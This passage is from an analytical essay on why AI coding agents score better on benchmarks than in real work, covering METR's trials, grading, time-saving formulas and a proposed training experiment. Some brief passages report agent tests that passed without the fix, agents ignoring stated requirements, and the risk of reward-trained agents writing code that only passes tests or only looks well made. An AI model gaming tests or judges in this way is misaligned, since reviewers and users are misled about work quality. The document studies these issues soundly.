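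Experts find fewer faults when they judge only whether the code does its job. In *SecProbe* (2026), an expert judged only 8 of 100 security patches that had passed the tests to be incomplete. Much of the gap in other studies therefore seems to be about maintainability and project conventions.

Whether it is fair to hold agents to unstated standards depends on the test's purpose. A new contributor can learn most of a project's customs by reading its code, and METR chose well-documented projects with public discussions. An agent that ignores those customs makes work for someone else, even if its mistake is understandable. But the failure is weak evidence that the agent could not have followed the rule if told.

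### Better instructions or better rewards?

Missing documentation and tests are the easiest defects to address with instructions. In 2025, METR prompted the agent to check its work and explain how to test it, but did not mention the project's documentation. A reminder might have prevented many of those defects. Instructions could also settle open questions, such as what a function should return.

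Agents don't always follow instructions. The same prompt told the agent to run any linting steps in the project, yet 11 of the 15 pull requests had formatting, linting or typing errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, but *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) found a similar problem with four other models. Li took requirements from real code reviews and included them in the task. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (about a third) still broke these requirements.

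Reinforcement learning could make agents more careful about such rules, because a program can check many of them. A linter can detect bad formatting, and Li wrote separate tests for the review requirements. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. That check would have caught the 17 sets of tests in *Merged, Not Measured* that passed without the fix. More complete automatic grading can detect these defects without a human judge.

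Behavioral tests give the same score to two programs that behave identically, even if one is easier to maintain. The emoji function and the split warnings are both examples. Training a model only on such tests would not favor the more maintainable version. Limiting patch length would discourage some verbose code, but it could also discourage useful explanations. Choosing the right existing function or anticipating future changes to the code requires judgment about the whole project.

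METR suggests that AI judges might supply training rewards for this kind of work. If they can do so reliably, the gap is less likely to be a lasting obstacle. But an agent trained to satisfy a judge may learn to write code that only looks well made.

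## What assisted trials and autonomous tests can show about each other

METR reviewed agents' code from its developer trial partly to explain why two of its results were, as it acknowledged, somewhat in tension (METR, 2025). It had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Yet the developers in the trial, who mostly used that model or its predecessor, took 19% longer when they could use AI, and many of their tasks were about an hour long.

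The first result comes from an autonomous test and the second from an assisted trial. Autonomous tests are easier to repeat for each new model, but they don't show how much time people save, because that also depends on how long people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. For the same reason, an assisted trial doesn't show how often an agent would succeed alone.

### Three explanations for the slowdown

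When METR announced the trial, it offered three ways to reconcile the results. The trial might understate what AI can do, benchmarks and anecdotes might overstate it, or each might be accurate for different tasks.

The trial could have understated the model's ability if developers used it badly or through a weak scaffold. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, notes that METR uses a lot of effort and tokens to get the best from a model on its benchmarks, and that Cursor may not have done the same. But METR also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own, without the developers, on 18 of the trial's tasks, and METR staff found at least three kinds of defect in every pull request they reviewed. The developers' prompting can't explain those defects, but the scaffold might, since METR's agent used a basic one.

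METR's second trial pointed to a time saving, but it used newer tools, so it doesn't show that the first trial's estimate of a 19% slowdown was wrong for early 2025. (*Vibe Coding* describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, apparently through a misreading of METR's minus sign.) The 19% estimate is more clearly out of date. METR now thinks AI is probably responsible for most of a roughly twofold acceleration in Anthropic's model development, which would be surprising if AI still slowed skilled programmers down.

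The case that benchmarks overstate ability is stronger, at least for software. The agent's 38% pass rate on the 18 tasks was close to what a one-hour time horizon would predict for work of that length. METR therefore concluded that the core of the real work was no harder for the agent than the benchmark tasks. The shortfall appeared only when people judged the code. METR had picked tasks with good tests, which may be better defined than most, but the comparison still kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the grading.

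The results on Senior SWE-Bench suggest that tests still overstate how much agent code is usable, though by less than before. The developers' own estimates showed that anecdotes were also misleading in early 2025.

The remaining explanation, that the studies measured different tasks, is almost certainly partly true. Becker says the trial's developers ranked about third on average among contributors to their projects, so they might need only half an hour for a job that takes one of METR's newcomers an hour. But any two studies use somewhat different tasks, so this explanation could reconcile almost any pair of results. It is informative only if it specifies which differences matter and by how much.

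### When does an agent save time?

A simple model, like the one that Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval, makes some of those differences explicit. A task takes *h* minutes by hand. With an agent, prompting and review take *c* minutes, and the person accepts the work with probability *p* or else starts again. The expected time is

$$T = c + (1 - p)h$$

so the agent saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. The table applies this to a one-hour task with 20 minutes of prompting and review.

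| Chance that the person accepts the work | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 minutes |
| 20% | 68 minutes |
| 33% | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes |
| 100% | 20 minutes |

A capable agent can slow down an expert. If each attempt with the agent takes 20 minutes and half of them fail, the person has to do the task by hand after each failure. A maintainer who knows the code and needs only 30 minutes by hand would then take an average of 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 minutes, or 17% longer. A newcomer who needs an hour by hand would take an average of 50 minutes with the same agent, or 17% less.

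An agent that usually fails can still save time when its work is quick to check, as might be the case for a bug that is hard to find but easy to confirm as fixed. With a 20% success rate, a four-hour task and the same 20 minutes of prompting and review, the expected time is 212 minutes, a saving of 28. If prompting and review took 80 minutes, the expected time would be 272 minutes, which is 32 minutes longer than doing the task without the agent.

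Dividing by *h* shows how the two kinds of study are related:

$$\text{change in completion time} = \frac{c}{h} - p$$

An assisted trial measures how much time the agent saves or adds, and an autonomous test estimates *p*, the agent's success rate. Neither gives *c*/*h*, the time spent using the agent relative to doing the task by hand. METR's 19% slowdown fits an agent that succeeds 14% of the time if this ratio is 33%, or 50% of the time if it is 69%. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index would mean a 31% time saving if the ratio were 10%, and a 19% slowdown if it were 60%.

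METR (2026) makes a similar point in a note on the limits of time horizons. To convert a horizon into a speedup, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. They could measure this with something like screen recordings or Cursor's logs.

The success rate in the formula is also the rate at which *people* accept the work. At the 38% that METR's agent achieved on tests, the one-hour task would take about 57 minutes, a small saving. If people would accept only half of the code that passes, the rate falls to 19% and the task takes about 69 minutes, so weak grading alone can make a loss look like a saving.

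People can also choose when to use an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and a person does equal numbers of each. Each task takes an hour by hand, and trying the agent takes 20 minutes of prompting and review.

| Tasks on which the person uses the agent | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes |
| All | 50 minutes |
| Only those it does well | 43 minutes |
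| Only those it does badly | 67 minutes |

Someone who always chose correctly when to use AI would never lose time by having it available. A trial with better-informed users than METR's could therefore get a different result from the same model.

The average slowdown also doesn't show how often AI helped. Lijo (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Counting the Bandages* and found that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Suppose three tasks take 60, 90 and 120 minutes without AI, and three similar ones take 50, 80 and 200 minutes with it. The average time is 22% higher with AI, yet AI may have saved ten minutes on each of two tasks and added 80 minutes to the third.

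### Reused drafts, missed errors and parallel work

People often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. If a repair takes *r* minutes, the expected time becomes *c* + (1 − *p*)*r*. By METR's rough estimates, fixing the agent's pull requests would take 36 minutes less on average than doing the tasks by hand. So even an agent whose work was never acceptable as delivered would save time if prompting and the initial review took less than 36 minutes. The same agent would score zero on an autonomous test with all-or-nothing grading.

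Finishing an agent's work can also take longer than expected. Becker describes a two-part job in which the agent can do only the first part, and the person must understand how it was done before starting the second. Suppose each part takes 30 minutes by hand. The agent does the first in 10 minutes, but the person then spends 25 minutes working out what it did, so the whole job takes 65 minutes instead of 60.

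The model also assumes that people recognize bad work. Lijo argues that a time saving means little without a count of the errors that get through, and combines the two in one number:

$$\text{break-even cost of an error} = \frac{\text{minutes saved per task}}{\text{extra errors per task}}$$

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. Calculating this requires an independent check of the finished work in both groups of a trial.

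How many errors get through depends on how long people check. In Lijo's model, a careful person keeps checking until the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify another minute. That point comes when the chance falls to

$$q^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{D - R}$$

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, *D* is the time lost if it is missed, and *R* is the time needed to repair it. If κ is 5 minutes, *D* is 600 minutes and *R* is 10 minutes, *q*\* is about 0.85%.

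A worse draft takes longer to check, but the person stops when the same number of errors remain. If an agent's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the person can reach that point about 11.5 minutes sooner. An autonomous test would show a large improvement in quality, while an assisted trial would show only a gain in speed. This depends on people knowing the error rate and checking the optimal amount, which real users may not do.

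Becker suggests that developers might need an agent to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they could accept its suggestions quickly. By Lijo's formula, with the same search and repair times, skipping the check makes sense only if a missed error would waste less than 110 minutes at a 5% error rate, or less than 510 minutes at 1%. Establishing that an agent is reliable enough also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.2%.

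People who trust an agent too much will look faster in a trial that only measures time. In Lijo's example, someone who believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 20% finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but is 33.5 minutes worse off once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking briefs of nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

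People may not behave like that reviewer. Lijo also cites an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its ability. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or checked little because a mistake in an experiment has no consequences for them.

Evidence from software teams is mixed. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. In Chen and Stratton's data, bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

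Agents can also run while the person does something else. Suppose 12 of the 20 minutes of prompting and review in the first example are waiting time. If the person spends those 12 minutes on other useful work, only the other eight count toward the task. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time then cuts the average task time from 60 minutes to 56 instead of raising it to 68, and the break-even success rate falls from 33% to 13%.

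Supervision time may not fall in proportion as agents improve. METR's note warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer. If a person intervenes five times instead of ten, but each intervention takes ten minutes instead of five, they save no time. Once agents rarely fail, the time spent on prompting and review limits the speedup. In the first example, even a perfect agent would make the person only three times as fast. Lijo calculates that review time limits GPT-5's speedup on GDPval to 3.6 times, however good its work is.

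### Which causes have researchers isolated?

To measure how much one cause contributes to the gap between benchmark scores and practice, researchers have to change only that cause. They have done this for some causes but not others.

| Possible cause | Studies that varied it | Studies that left it mixed with other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | GDPval, with shortened requests | METR's first trial; Epoch's staff tasks |
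| Unstated standards | No clean comparison | METR's reviews of agent code; Epoch's staff tasks |
| Weak grading | METR's reviews of agent code; Senior SWE-Bench; the Remote Labor Index's AI judge | Comparisons between different benchmarks |
| Limited tools or budget | GDPval, with more reasoning and a better prompt | The Remote Labor Index since its launch |
| Choice of tasks | None at random | GDPval compared with the Remote Labor Index; comparisons between assisted trials |
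| Human habits | Lijo, but only with an AI reviewer | METR's trials; Shen and Tamkin's trial |

The evidence is best for weak grading, because several studies graded the same work twice. The evidence on missing context is also direct, but it comes from one old model. Bennett and colleagues' trial in India should add to it by comparing written specifications with interviews.

It is harder to tell whether an agent failed because a standard was unstated or because it didn't follow a standard it knew. Agents in Li's test often broke requirements that the task did state, so unstated standards can't explain every failure. A study could separate the two causes by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the requirements stated, and having the same reviewers judge both sets of work.

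Tools and budgets clearly affect scores, but they usually change along with the model. Patwardhan and colleagues changed them separately from the model. More reasoning improved the results of both OpenAI models they tested. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work also helped, but the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%.

Early agents on the Remote Labor Index had some handicaps that had little to do with their ability. Brand and Burnham point out that popular programs such as Photoshop did not run on the test's Linux desktop, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. Another setup steered agents toward a particular video generator that had trouble rendering text, so their videos had the same problem. The organizers added software and extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, but it still scored only about 4%. These changes may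 have helped later models more.

These causes interact, so nobody can divide the gap neatly among them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks without being told a project's documentation rules. It passes the tests on 60, but reviewers accept only 30. With the rules in the prompt, it still passes the tests on 60, but reviewers accept 50. Stating the rules therefore raises the score by 20 points under human review but leaves it unchanged under automatic grading. Both the missing rules and the weak grading contributed to the original 30-point gap, and the share attributed to each depends on which one the researchers fix first.

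### Does the gap show that training is unrealistic?

It is plausible, as METR's note suggests, that agents do better on benchmarks than in real work because developers train them extensively on the same kind of automatically graded task. To avoid overstating real performance, benchmark makers would have to build more realistic environments than developers use for training, which METR says is hard.

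The weaker results on judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update fit this account. But Newsroom America gives another reason for them: reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A more realistic environment would not necessarily solve that problem, because it lies in the reward. An agent could train in a perfect copy of a real office and still learn to write code that only passes tests.

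The field studies can't distinguish these explanations because they all used models that had already finished training, and none randomly assigned models to more or less realistic training. Comparing models from different developers doesn't solve this, since the models also differ in size, data, training methods and scaffolds. GDPval's experiment with shorter requests changed the test, not the training, so it shows that missing context hurts performance but not that training with missing context would have helped.

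The studies therefore show a shortfall, but they don't show that unrealistic training caused it. A rise in scores isn't enough to identify the cause either. Fable 5.2 may have done so much better than Fable 5.1 on freelance projects because it trained in more realistic environments, but better general ability or more training on video and 3D design could have had the same effect.

### An experiment that would isolate realism

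Researchers could randomly divide several copies of one model into two groups. One group would train in tidy environments with complete briefs, clean files and tools that always work. The other would train on the same tasks under more realistic conditions, with facts scattered among old files, slow or faulty tools, and a simulated colleague who gives information only when asked. Both groups would receive the same amount of training and be graded the same way. Each group would need several training runs, because two runs can turn out differently by chance.

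Every copy would then take a standard benchmark and attempt real jobs, assigned at random. Clients or employers would judge the work without knowing which copy had done it. The effect of realistic training on the gap would be

$$(B_{\text{tidy}} - F_{\text{tidy}}) - (B_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{real}})$$

where *B* is the success rate on the benchmark and *F* is the success rate on real jobs.

| Possible result for the realistically trained copies | Benchmark | Real jobs | Gap |
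|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison: copies trained in tidy environments | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Realism closes part of the gap | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Training is better in general | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Realism makes no difference | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% on real jobs, researchers would need about 385 jobs per group, which is more than the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. They would need even more if training runs varied a lot. Adding two groups with stricter grading during training would separate the effect of realism from the effect of the reward. Researchers could also compare the copies in an assisted trial, as METR's pilot did with two different models.

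Several groups have tried the training half of this experiment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) compares the same small model trained on office tasks in either the benchmark's own software or a simulation of it. Training in the simulation led to higher scores, with 64.7 against 60.8 on tasks involving two applications and 34.5 against 28.6 on those involving three. The researchers attribute this to the simulation's more helpful feedback. The original software gave only short, fixed error messages, whereas the simulation could report, for example, that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Because the two environments differed in feedback as well as realism, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

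*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also reports that training in a simulated environment can surpass training in a real one. The simulation could be controlled to create problems that rarely occur in real use, which exposed weaknesses in the agent. Training with this control raised scores by 12.3 points on one benchmark and 16.3 on another, far more than training in a simulation without it.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to search in fictional worlds generated entirely by rules. The agents' skills carried over to real searches, but agents trained on real Wikipedia pages did better on benchmarks drawn from those same pages. All three of these studies used benchmarks for the final test, so they don't show which kind of training leads to work more acceptable to a client.

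Some developers already try to make training environments realistic. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's coding model trained in environments that imitated real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training in a detailed simulated workplace and credits the environment's quality, diversity and realism for skills that transferred to other tasks. How much realism contributed is unknown without a matched model trained on tasks that are equally good and varied but less realistic.

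The field half of the experiment is also feasible. *R^3* (2026) compares two models that revise advertisements to comply with a platform's rules. In a three-day live test, advertisers adopted revisions from the model with extra reinforcement learning 21% more often than those from the model with only supervised training. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a much larger live test, with nearly two million visitors to Taobao's shopping streams. The new system raised product-page views per visitor by 0.9%, but it differed from the old one in its scaffold as well as its model. No published study appears to have combined the two halves by training matched copies of a model at different levels of realism and then giving them real work.
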